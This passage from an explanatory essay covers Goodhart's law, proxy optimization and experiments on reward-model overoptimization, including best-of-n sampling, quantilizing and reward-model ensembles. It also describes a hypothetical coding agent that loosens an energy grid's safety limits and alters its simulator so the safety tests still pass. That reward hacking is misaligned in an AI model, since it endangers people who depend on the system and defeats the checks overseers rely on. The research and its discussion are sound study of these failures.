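Suppose half of the city's schemes retime traffic signals and half build tunnels. True savings have the same distribution for both types, with an average of 10 hours and a standard deviation of 2. The city knows a lot about signals, so its forecast errors have a standard deviation of only 1 hour for signals, compared with 6 for tunnels. The formula gives k = 0.8 for signals and 0.1 for tunnels. A signal scheme forecast to save 14 hours is expected to save 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 13.2, while a tunnel forecast to save 18 is expected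 to save 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 10.8, so the city should retime the signals despite the lower forecast.

Ignoring reliability makes a wide search much less effective. If the city ranks 5,000 schemes of each kind by raw forecast, the top one will almost certainly be a tunnel, with a forecast saving of about 33 hours and an expected saving of 12.3. If the city first shrank each forecast according to its reliability, it would pick a signal scheme that saves about 16.6. Even considering only ten signal schemes would be slightly better than the raw ranking, since the best of those should save 12.8. A wider search can therefore lead to a worse choice, even when every error is normal and unbiased, if the added options have noisier scores and the institution ranks all the options by raw score.

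The problem is worse if the city sees only the forecasts and doesn't know which schemes are tunnels, whose forecasts are less reliable. A scheme with a forecast of 14 hours might well be a signal scheme, and schemes with that forecast save 11.6 hours on average. A scheme with a forecast of 18 is almost certainly a tunnel, and the average saving is only 10.9. The scheme with the higher forecast is worse on average because a forecast that high is mainly evidence of noise. Once nearly all the high scorers are tunnels, the average saving rises slightly with the forecast again, but a forecast would have to exceed 25 hours to be as promising as one of 14.

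Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, applied this reasoning to people and firms. In their model, performance depends on skill and on how strongly early success increases later success, and the strength of that feedback varies more than skill does. A lucky start with strong feedback can carry someone of ordinary ability to the top, so the highest performers are, on average, less skilled than those just below them.

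*A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) reports an analysis of 8,297 acts on the US Billboard 100 between 1980 and 2008. Acts with a Top 20 hit reached only between 40 and 45 on average with their next single. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best prospects for their next single. The next single's position is itself noisy and partly self-reinforcing, so this is weak evidence about talent, but it is better evidence that a top score can predict a worse next result than a slightly lower score does.

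As more options compete, the winner is more likely to be one whose performance varies widely. Liu and Tsay describe a 1991 model by March in which firms draw their performance from normal distributions with different averages and spreads. As the number of firms grows, the average matters less to who finishes first, and eventually the firm with the largest spread is likely to win whatever its average. A similar effect applies to forecasters. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme success can be a sign of poor judgment. A city that picks its forecasting software by its most spectacular correct prediction may therefore end up with an unreliable product.

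AI-made lists probably mix reliable and unreliable scores. GPT-3.5's weak agreement with investors on innovativeness suggests that novelty is hard to score, though it doesn't show that novel plans get noisier scores overall. An institution can guard against the problem by estimating the error in each score, shrinking noisier scores further toward the average, and ranking on the adjusted scores. But it will have the fewest past results for its most novel options, so the errors in their scores will be hard to estimate.

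## When does selecting harder make the outcome worse?

When forecasts are equally reliable for every scheme and their errors are normally distributed and independent of the goal, a wider search finds a better scheme on average, although the forecast overstates its value by more. A wider search finds a worse scheme on average only if the proxy behaves differently at high scores or its errors break these assumptions. Researchers have worked out several such conditions, some much more plausible than others for a city or a company.

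### Crossing a fixed boundary

In an invented example, each option's score comes from a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For scores up to 3, the goal value equals the score. Above 3, every option is harmful, with a goal value of −3. Despite this change of regime, the score is an excellent proxy overall, with a correlation of 0.97 between score and goal value across all options.

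A normal score exceeds the boundary of 3 with probability 0.00135. An institution that adopts the top scorer avoids harm only if all n options score below that boundary, so its chance of adopting a harmful option is 1 − (1 − 0.00135)ⁿ.

| Options scored (n) | Expected top score | Chance that the winner is harmful | Expected goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 13% | 1.7 |
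| 1,000 | 3.2 | 74% | −1.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | nearly 100% | −3.0 |

As the number of options rises from 10 to 1,000, the expected top score roughly doubles, but the chance of harm rises about 55-fold. Each added option might fall beyond the boundary, and any that does will outscore every safe one. The expected value of the goal is highest at about 50 options and falls after that.

Institutions get little warning from experience. A city that has built the highest-scoring of ten schemes every year for 50 years has about an even chance of never having built a harmful one. If it then searches 10,000 schemes, the winning score will probably exceed its previous highest by less than one standard deviation, but that small increase is enough to make harm almost certain.

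Repetition among the options reduces the risk of choosing a harmful one. If only 200 of 4,000 options are distinct, as in Si, Yang and Hashimoto's test, that risk falls from over 99 percent to 24 percent.

The number of options that gives an institution an even chance of harm depends on where the boundary lies. It is about 500 with a boundary at 3, about 22,000 with a boundary at 4, and about 2.4 million with a boundary at 5. The example shows how quickly a wide search could lead to harm, but it isn't evidence that real proxies have boundaries so close to ordinary scores.

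*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an even simpler case, in which a language model can produce only three outputs. Two of them each appear 49 percent of the time and have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2 percent of the time and has a true quality of only 0.4, but it has a lot of an irrelevant feature that raises the score. The scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 respectively, so the score correlates with quality overall but ranks the worst output first. If a developer draws several outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, the expected quality rises from 0.74 with one draw to 0.84 with four, then falls to 0.47 with a hundred.

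### Errors with heavy tails

A proxy can also fail without any boundary if a few options have enormous errors. Suppose a misplaced decimal point multiplies one forecast in 5,000 by ten. A city that scores ten schemes will almost never encounter this error, but one that scores 10,000 has an 86 percent chance of encountering it at least once. The affected scheme will then rank first, even though it is probably about average. An engineer would presumably notice a forecast of 100 hours, but smaller mistakes are harder to spot.

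An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Normal errors are light-tailed, because the chance of a very large one falls much faster than that. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove how much this matters. They write the proxy as the goal plus an error, accept every option whose proxy is at least t, and ask what happens to the average goal of the accepted options as t rises without limit. They prove two results that bear on search:

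- **Heavy-tailed error (Theorem 5).** The average goal of the accepted options returns to the average of all options. This requires the error to be independent of the goal and the goal to have a finite average. The error must also be *subexponential*, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, which means that when two errors have a very large sum, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. Finally, the goal's tail must be lighter than the error's by a wide enough margin.
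- **Light-tailed error (Theorem 6).** The average goal of the accepted options rises without limit. This also requires independence and a goal with a finite average, and the goal must have no upper bound. The error's tail must fall faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does.

With heavy-tailed error, almost every top score eventually comes from a large error, so the score reveals almost nothing about the goal.

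The next table compares the two kinds of error in an invented case. The goal has a standard deviation of 1. Both errors are independent of the goal and have a standard deviation of 0.87. One error is normally distributed, and the other exceeds x with probability 1/(1 + x)³.

| Share of options accepted | Average goal with normal error | Average goal with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
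| 2.8% | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.56% | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.08% | 2.6 | 0.3 |

An institution that accepted about one option in ten could not tell from its results whether its error was light-tailed or heavy-tailed. If it then became a hundred times as selective, its gain over choosing at random would double with light-tailed error and nearly vanish with heavy-tailed error. For heavy-tailed error, Theorem 5 predicts that very hard selection will do worse than mild selection and eventually no better than a lottery, but it doesn't predict disaster. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, as the value of inventions might, harder selection can keep improving results.

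Both theorems assume that the error is independent of the goal, an assumption that Kwa and colleagues say seems to fail in practice. In their example, goal values follow a standard normal distribution. Options with goal values between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every goal value, but nearly all the highest scores belong to middling options with large positive errors. The expected goal value of the accepted options never rises above 1, however strict the threshold. This resembles the city's problem with signals and tunnels, except that here the best and worst options have the reliable scores.

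*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption. It defines a *weak* case, in which the proxy and goal are no longer correlated among the options above a threshold, and a *strong* case, in which the expected value of the goal falls as the threshold rises. An institution could check its past decisions for both, but it would need outcomes for its highest-scoring options, which are the ones it has seen least.

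Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of two reward models' score distributions. The small model was based on Pythia 1.4B, and the medium-sized one was Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The small model's scores on random text looked approximately normal, as did Starling's on Llama's text. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

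Because random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, the researchers then used an optimization method to search for text that Starling would score highly. The best text scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text, and Llama would almost never have generated it. This is reasonably good but indirect evidence that neither reward model had extremely heavy tails. The researchers measured scores, which combine goal and error, and could search only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

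If reward models have light-tailed errors, heavy tails can't explain why optimizing a reward model too far reduced true quality in other experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on true quality, so that whatever earns an undeserved high score also tends to make the text worse. They add that other reward models may have heavier tails than the two they tested.

These measurements provide very little evidence about forecasts of travel time or profit, whose errors come from quite different sources. Capping the score is one possible precaution, because it limits how much any error can count, but it also hides real differences at the top. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent with capped rewards, which would have no incentive to account for the size of a huge gain or loss.

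### Leaving out part of the goal

A proxy can measure one thing perfectly and still leave out other things people value. If those things need the same money, space or attention as the thing being measured, optimizing the proxy will use up the resources they need.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this as a system that controls several attributes of the world. People want more of every attribute, but a resource constraint limits the total. The proxy includes only some of the attributes, and the system keeps changing the world to increase the proxy.

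Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true goal is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy because the other two are harder to measure.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at about 6.8 each, for a total of 17.6. Shifting resources toward the proxy raises the goal at first, because revenue and engagement have been getting too few. When all four attributes reach 5, the proxy has risen from 4 to 10 and the goal is at its maximum of 20. If the system continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, the proxy rises to 14.1, but the goal falls to 14.1 as well, below its starting value of 17.6.

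This reversal happens because each further unit of revenue reduces the other attributes by more than the last one did. If each unit reduced well-being by the same amount, more revenue would always be worth having when that amount was half a unit, and never when it was two. Diminishing returns have a similar effect, since the tenth minute saved on a commute is probably worth less than the first.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two main conditions, optimizing any such proxy eventually makes people worse off by an arbitrarily large amount. First, moving too far in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable (loosely, a mathematical property called compactness). Returns that diminish toward zero are enough for this if the attributes contribute separately to the goal and to resource use, and if each always uses at least some minimum amount of resources. Second,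 at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to outweigh the gains.

Cities partly fit this description. Their budgets are limited, road space takes land from parks and housing, and no forecast of time saved includes everything residents want. But many omitted attributes have floors. If the law caps traffic noise, for example, a road scheme can make the city only so loud, which limits the loss.

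The theorem also assumes that the system optimizes the proxy as far as possible. A city that picks from 10,000 candidate schemes may not come close to the highest forecast its budget allows. Depending on where it starts, the wider search might take it only through the early part of the process, where the proxy and the goal still rise together. The theorem shows that a peak exists but not where it is.

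Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to have the system hold the omitted attributes constant, if it can, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. The other is for people to keep updating the proxy to include whichever attributes matter most in the current state, which works if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

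Institutions already do something like this when they add a noise limit after complaints about a new road. Narrow searches help them make such corrections in time, because each year's chosen option tends to be only a little more extreme than earlier ones. Going from 10 options to 10,000 could take the city past the peak in a single decision, before anyone has had a reason to revise the proxy.

### Optimizing over everything that could happen

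For road schemes, the measure omits a few obvious attributes, such as noise, safety and green space. When the range of possible outcomes is much larger, nobody could list everything that might go wrong. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective in such a setting will tend to cause a catastrophe.

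They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a chosen safety threshold between two baselines. The higher baseline is the value of the best behavior someone could choose while knowing nothing about the environment or people's preferences. For example, a robot with untrained, random controls would probably just fall over. The lower baseline is the value that results when a highly capable system optimizes an objective unrelated to what people want.

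Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about people's preferences that an objective must contain to avoid catastrophe:

required bits ≥ (1 ÷ p) × D.

Here p is the average chance that a capable system could bring about a specific outcome if it tried, taken for the outcome where that chance is highest. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the lower baseline. If the threshold is 0.5 and the lower baseline is effectively 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is also one in a million, the objective must contain at least 2.3 million bits of information about what people want.

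The 1 ÷ p appears because any single good outcome may be impossible, so the objective has to cover enough good outcomes that at least one will probably be achievable.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. It assumes that the designer fixes the objective in advance, and that the system correctly predicts how the environment will respond and finds the behavior that maximizes the objective. It also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other. These values must also be unrelated to which outcomes the system can bring about.

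A city ranking road schemes is far from meeting these conditions. Its forecasting model contains limited information about how drivers will respond, and the city compares 10,000 designs, not every possible future. Similar roads tend to have similar effects, so the city can learn from the ones it has built. It can also change its forecasting method between decisions.

Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption that outcomes are unrelated by sorting them into independent groups whose members all have the same value. They argue that the required information may still be enormous, because reaching any outcome in a group may be nearly as hard as reaching one particular outcome. That could be true of the entire future of a complex software system, but it seems much less true of road schemes, where "a quieter street with slightly faster buses" describes a large group of outcomes that a city could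 reach in many ways.

The result is more relevant to institutions that give an AI system open-ended control. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that designers can usually fix any particular failure of this kind once they know about it, but are concerned that there are too many to anticipate.

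They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can communicate, there is some objective and some limit on optimization that together do better than uninformed behavior. The limit keeps the system's choices close to a safe starting distribution. The theorem requires that some of the uninformed behaviors that look equally good are actually better than others. It shows only that a suitable combination exists, so a city that already has a proxy can't use it to work out how hard to optimize.

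### Drawing at random from the top 1 percent

*Quantilizing* is one way to limit optimization. An institution chooses at random from the top few percent of options instead of adopting the top scorer. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed this in a 2016 workshop paper. A later post, *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, presents it as a way to deal with extremal Goodhart.

In the example with the boundary at 3, 0.135 percent of all options are harmful, and they all fall within the top 1 percent. A random draw from that group is therefore harmful 0.135 ÷ 1 = 13.5 percent of the time. That rate hardly changes with n once the list contains several hundred options. Adopting the top scorer among 10,000, however, is almost certain to cause harm. The expected goal value is about 1.8 for the random draw and −3.0 for the top scorer.

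Taylor proved a more general version. Choosing from the top 1 percent makes any option at most 100 times as likely as it was in the original distribution, so the expected cost is at most 100 times as high. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the guarantee in terms of performance. If the proxy never understates the goal, the expected goal is at least

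average score of the top group − k ÷ q,

where q is the share of options in the top group and k is the average amount by which the proxy overstates the goal across all options. In the boundary example, this gives 2.67 − 0.0085 ÷ 0.01, or about 1.8, which matches the direct calculation.

The institution still has to choose q, and it can't tell which values are safe unless it knows where the boundary lies. Drawing from the top 10 percent would reduce the chance of harm to 1.35 percent and give an expected goal of about 1.7. Drawing from the top 0.1 percent would be harmful every time, since every option in that group scores above 3. A city that drew from the top 1 percent every year, with a 13.5 percent risk each time, would have about a 77 percent chance of building at least one harmful scheme in a decade.

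The protection also depends on where the options come from. Suppose an AI system refines every option before the draw, raising all the scores by one standard deviation, while the boundary stays at 3. Now 2.3 percent of the options are harmful, including all of the top 1 percent. To keep the guarantee, an institution needs to draw from options that are rarely harmful, such as unrefined proposals of the kind its own engineers would make.

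Carey tested quantilizing in three simple computer games with deliberately flawed proxies. In one, the goal was to make a simulated figure hop forward, but the proxy measured how far the figure leaned forward. A system trained to maximize the proxy made the figure fall over. Quantilizers, trained on the highest-scoring human demonstrations, did better than the proxy-maximizing system in all three games.

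Quantilizing compared less favorably with plain imitation, which copies all the demonstrations regardless of score. It clearly beat imitation only in the hopping game, and only when it used the top 1 percent of demonstrations. It did somewhat worse in the other two games, including a pinball game, the only one of the three where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey also shows that if the proxy can understate the goal but can't overstate it by much, either maximizing the proxy or imitating the demonstrations has a better guarantee than quantilizing.

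If no boundary exists, quantilizing loses much of the benefit of a wide search. When the goal equals the score everywhere, a draw from the top 1 percent averages 2.67, while the best of 10,000 averages 3.85. In the earlier example with normal forecasting errors, the city would save about 13.8 hours a year per resident instead of 15.4. Adding more schemes to the list would barely increase the savings, because the average of the top 1 percent stays about the same.

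The city could get almost the same result as quantilizing a list of 10,000 schemes by scoring only 100 and building the best. With a boundary at 3, that carries a 13 percent chance of harm, and without one it averages 2.5. Quantilizing is slightly better when there is no boundary, but perhaps not by enough to justify the extra 9,900 forecasts.

With 10,000 options, quantilizing gains about 4.8 over picking the top scorer if there is a boundary at 3, and loses about 1.2 if there isn't. On these numbers, an institution should quantilize if it thinks the chance of such a boundary is more than about one in five.

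## What did experiments with reward models find?

To find out where a proxy stops tracking its goal, someone has to know the true value of the highest-scoring options, and institutions rarely do. Researchers who study language models get around this by using a large reward model's score, called the *gold reward*, to stand in for the goal. They train a smaller reward model to imitate the large one, select text by the small model's score, which is the proxy, and check how the large model scores the same text.

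*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 OpenAI paper by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, introduced this setup. The gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model marked the better answer in each pair. This produced 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained the proxies on 90% of them and kept the rest for testing. They then used *best-of-n*, drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, for n up to 60,000. The city does the same when it builds the scheme with the best forecast.

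One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten answers was "A sponge". The best of 100 described a tornado, and the best of 30,000 described a pothole. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 to 0.95, while the gold reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34 and then rose to 0.55. Results for single prompts vary erratically, so the researchers averaged over many.

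The riddle also shows that the gold reward isn't a perfect measure of the right answer, since the gold model scored the pothole above the sponge. Gao and colleagues describe this as their main limitation. The experiments measure the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not any gap between the gold model and what people want.

### Measuring how hard best-of-n selects

Gao and colleagues measured selection by *KL divergence*, which is how far the winning answers have moved from the original distribution of answers. Its unit here is the nat, which comes from using natural logarithms. For best-of-n,

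KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

If an answer outscores a share u of possible answers, choosing the highest-scoring of n draws makes it n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as it was in a single draw, because there are n chances to draw it and it has to beat the other n − 1 answers. KL is the average logarithm of this factor among the chosen answers, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so KL equals log n − (n − 1)/n.

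The researchers used the square root of KL, which they called d. It is about 1.2 when n is 10 and about 3.2 when n is 60,000. If scores are normally distributed, the winner's expected lead over the average, in standard deviations, is 1.3 to 1.4 times d for any n from 10 to a million. So d is roughly proportional to that lead and grows just as slowly.

### How gold reward rises and falls

Averaged over prompts, gold reward followed a simple curve:

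gold reward = d(α − βd).

Gao and colleagues scaled gold reward so that an average answer scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. Gold reward rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β), and returns to zero at d = α/β. The researchers chose this formula when they had seen results only up to n = 1,000. It then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which is a much stronger test than fitting data they already had.

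"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" interprets α as mainly reflecting regressional Goodhart. The proxy score rises roughly in a straight line with d, and gold reward rises more slowly from the start. If the proxy score rises by 2 for each unit of d and α is 1, gold reward initially rises by only 1, so half of the gain in proxy score is missing from the start, as it was with the city's forecasts.

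They attribute β mainly to extremal Goodhart. With only independent, normally distributed noise, gold reward would keep rising with the proxy score, so something else must be making it fall. As selection gets stronger, the winning answers look less like the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) gives the same explanation, that a reward model can be accurate on typical answers but not on the winners.

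This division is an interpretation of the curve's shape, and Gao and colleagues did not measure the two effects separately. Heavy-tailed noise could also bend the curve downward, though Kwa and colleagues' measurements of two other reward models make that less likely. I think the extremal reading is probably right, but the formula would fit equally well if it were wrong.

### How much harm does too much sampling do?

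The following coefficients are invented. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2, and the proxy score again rises by 2 for each unit of d.

| Answers scored (n) | d | Proxy score | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 2.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 3.8 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 5.0 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 5.7 | 1.22 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 6.3 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 7.2 | 1.02 |
| 2 × 10¹¹ | 5.00 | 10.0 | 0 |

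Gold reward peaks when the answer is picked from about 1,400. Picking from 60,000, more than 40 times as many, loses only 7 percent of the peak gain. The result is still clearly better than picking from ten, and the search would have to widen to about 5.7 million answers before the two were equal. The gain disappears completely only at around 200 billion answers.

After its peak, gold reward falls slowly as n grows, because KL depends on the logarithm of n. It returns to zero at twice the peak's d, and so at four times its KL. Whatever the values of α and β, the n at that point is roughly the fourth power of the peak's n, divided by 20. If the peak comes at 100 answers, gold reward stays above zero until about 5 million.

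A poor proxy allows much less search before the gains disappear. If gold reward peaks at 20 answers, then by the same formula it falls back to zero at just under 10,000, a number an AI system could easily score. Gao and colleagues didn't test the formula beyond 60,000 answers, so the larger figures here are extrapolations.

The result is much milder than in the earlier example with a fixed boundary, where the best of 10,000 options was almost certain to be harmful. But the reward-model curve is an average over many prompts, so some prompts could have a sharp boundary that the average doesn't show.

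The mild decline also makes overoptimization hard to detect. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reproduced Gao and colleagues' results with openly available models, a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and up to 12,500 answers per prompt. They had difficulty seeing the decline from best-of-n until they deliberately mislabeled 25 percent of the training comparisons. They chose 25 percent because human raters often disagree about that much, so the noisy version is probably more realistic.

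### Better proxies and more data

Gao and colleagues held the data constant and found that α and β changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, and that β fell as the proxy grew. With a larger proxy, gold reward therefore reached a higher peak, and it took more selection before gold reward began to fall.

More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Proxies of every size trained on fewer than that did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's preferences. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to gold reward, whereas training once on 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially.

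Gao and colleagues found about as much overoptimization when a larger language model wrote the answers. They compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model's answers were better to begin with and improved less with selection, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both models, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Because they tested only two sizes, this is limited evidence that a more capable generator doesn't by itself make overoptimization worse.

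Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured the benefit of training proxies on more data. They calculated the share of the proxy's gain that gold reward didn't match, with both scores in standard deviations. For the best of 64 answers, this share averaged 42 percent with proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25 percent with 20,000, and 17 percent with 80,000. The models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters. Even with 5,000 comparisons, gold reward matched more than half of the proxy's gain on average.

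### How wide a search can the data support?

Gao and colleagues found no formula for the effect of data as clean as the one for proxy size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They argue that the attainable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL budget, meaning the most that selection may move the distribution. Whichever is smaller, log M or K, sets the limit.

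The theory assumes that the true values of possible answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The selector learns about these values only from M comparisons, which involve at most 2M answers. If a share p of all possible answers is relevant to a given prompt, on average at most 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to it. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so choosing one gains nothing on average. Even with the exact value of every relevant answer that was compared, the selector could do no better than pick the best of about 2pM, which gains about σ√(2 log 2pM) by the earlier approximation.

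The KL budget imposes its own limit of σ√(2K), however much data there is. Combining the two gives

gain ≤ σ√(2 min[K, log(1 + 2pM)]).

For example, suppose there are 10,000 comparisons, and 1 percent of possible answers are relevant to each prompt. The data then cap the gain at about 3.3 standard deviations. For best-of-n, the KL limit reaches that level at roughly 550 answers. A search of 10,000 would move the distribution further, but the selector lacks the information to turn the extra movement into a larger gain. Raising the cap to match a search ten times as wide takes about ten times as many relevant comparisons.

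Gold reward falls after its peak because proxies give high scores to answers that the comparisons provide too little information about. The bound doesn't explain this fall. If a proxy gave each answer its true expected value, given the comparisons, wider search would stop raising gold reward but wouldn't lower it.

Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the formula that concerns data. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, found the search width at which each proxy achieved its highest average gold reward, and checked how that peak depended on M.

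For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak (R² = 0.992), compared with 80 percent for a curve based on √M and 57 percent for a straight line in M. Across all three proxy sizes, the √log M curve explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation when the labels always matched the gold model's preferences, and about 95 to 96 percent when noise made about a third of the labels differ from those preferences.

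The formula's exact form is less certain than these figures suggest. For the smallest proxy, log M fit about as well as √log M, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. Each fit used ten proxies, and the two curves have almost the same shape over the range tested. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, tests favored √log M. Aouad and colleagues also found that the gold scores they examined weren't normally distributed, so the formula seems to work even when one of its assumptions fails.

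Returns to data diminish quickly. If the gain were proportional to √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, raising it 10 percent above its level at 300,000 comparisons would take more than 4 million. Widening the search without more data eventually stops helping, and supporting a wider search takes much more data.

### Does gold reward always fall eventually?

An imperfect proxy can be safe to optimize. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks the options perfectly, so best-of-n keeps improving the outcome. The paper also summarizes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which, as optimization increases, the true reward can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

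*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) explains some of these differences for tasks with right and wrong answers, such as mathematics. If scores are normally distributed and wrong answers' scores vary more than right answers' scores, wrong answers can come to get the top score as n grows, much as the city's tunnels outranked its traffic signals.

The analysis also provides a warning test that needs only the proxy scores, not the gold reward. This would be useful wherever outcomes are hard to observe. However, the stopping method built on the test is designed for scores that separate right answers from wrong ones, and right answers might well not score higher on an unfamiliar kind of problem.

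In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern outside language models. They trained simulated agents in small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, on proxy rewards that differed from the true reward by varying amounts. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases. This percentage depends heavily on the researchers' choice of worlds and proxies, but it shows that a fall is common and far from inevitable.

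### Training on the proxy

Best-of-n can only choose among answers the language model would have written anyway. *Reinforcement learning* changes the model so that it writes higher-scoring answers, much as the advertiser kept revising one slogan.

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that gold reward followed d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. Training moved the model much further than sampling did. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, most training runs stayed under a KL of 150 nats, but a search would need more than 10⁶⁵ answers to reach that figure. Comparing the methods by KL exaggerates the difference in selection, because training uses much more KL for the same rise in proxy score. At equal proxy scores, Gao and colleagues found fairly similar gold rewards for the two methods, with a somewhat higher peak for training.

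The main risk of training is that it can continue long after sampling would have required too much compute. Coste and colleagues asked their models for the closest airport to Seattle. With a single reward model, best-of-n chose a one-sentence answer that named the right airport and added an irrelevant claim about flights from San Francisco. After reinforcement learning on a single reward model, the answer was a long paragraph that repeatedly called the airport a major hub.

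Gold reward can also level off during training. In reinforcement-learning runs by Wang and colleagues, between 41 and 66 percent of the final proxy gain had no matching gain in gold reward, but gold reward mostly stopped rising and ended no more than 0.1 standard deviations below its peak. They attribute the plateau to a penalty on KL divergence, a common safeguard that discourages the model from moving too far from where it started. Gao and colleagues found that such a penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early.

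Some newer methods train the language model directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three of these methods on summarizing Reddit posts, using GPT-4's judgments in place of gold reward. Performance again rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. When the limit on this movement was loose, most runs peaked within the first quarter of the training data.

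Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit these results well, though a best-of-n-type curve fit them about equally well. Larger models declined less. The 1-billion-parameter model got worse almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no decline with one of the three methods. This is consistent with the earlier finding about the size of the model that writes the text, because here the same model also learns the preferences.

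### Combining several reward models

If one reward model mistakenly gives an answer a very high score, another might not. Coste and colleagues trained five proxy reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values and the order of the data. They then tried three ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

When proxy scores were combined by taking the lowest or by penalizing disagreement, best-of-n showed no overoptimization at any width up to 12,500, even with noisy labels. At that width, the combined scores gave up to 30 percent more gold reward than single proxies when there was no label noise, and up to about 75 percent more when there was. Averaging alone didn't prevent overoptimization when the labels were noisy, because one very high score can still pull up the average. In reinforcement learning,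 the two cautious methods also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance.

Their five proxies also show that it is hard to identify a robust one in advance. The only proxy that didn't overoptimize had the worst results on held-out comparisons. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with equal test results would be equally robust. Accuracy on ordinary cases may predict robustness fairly well when proxies differ greatly in size and data, but it seems to be a poor way to choose among similar ones.

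*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall in reinforcement learning with another family of models. A single reward model with three separate scoring outputs did about as well as three full reward models, while using less computing power. However, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier evidence that combining scores in this way reduces overoptimisation but does not eliminate it.

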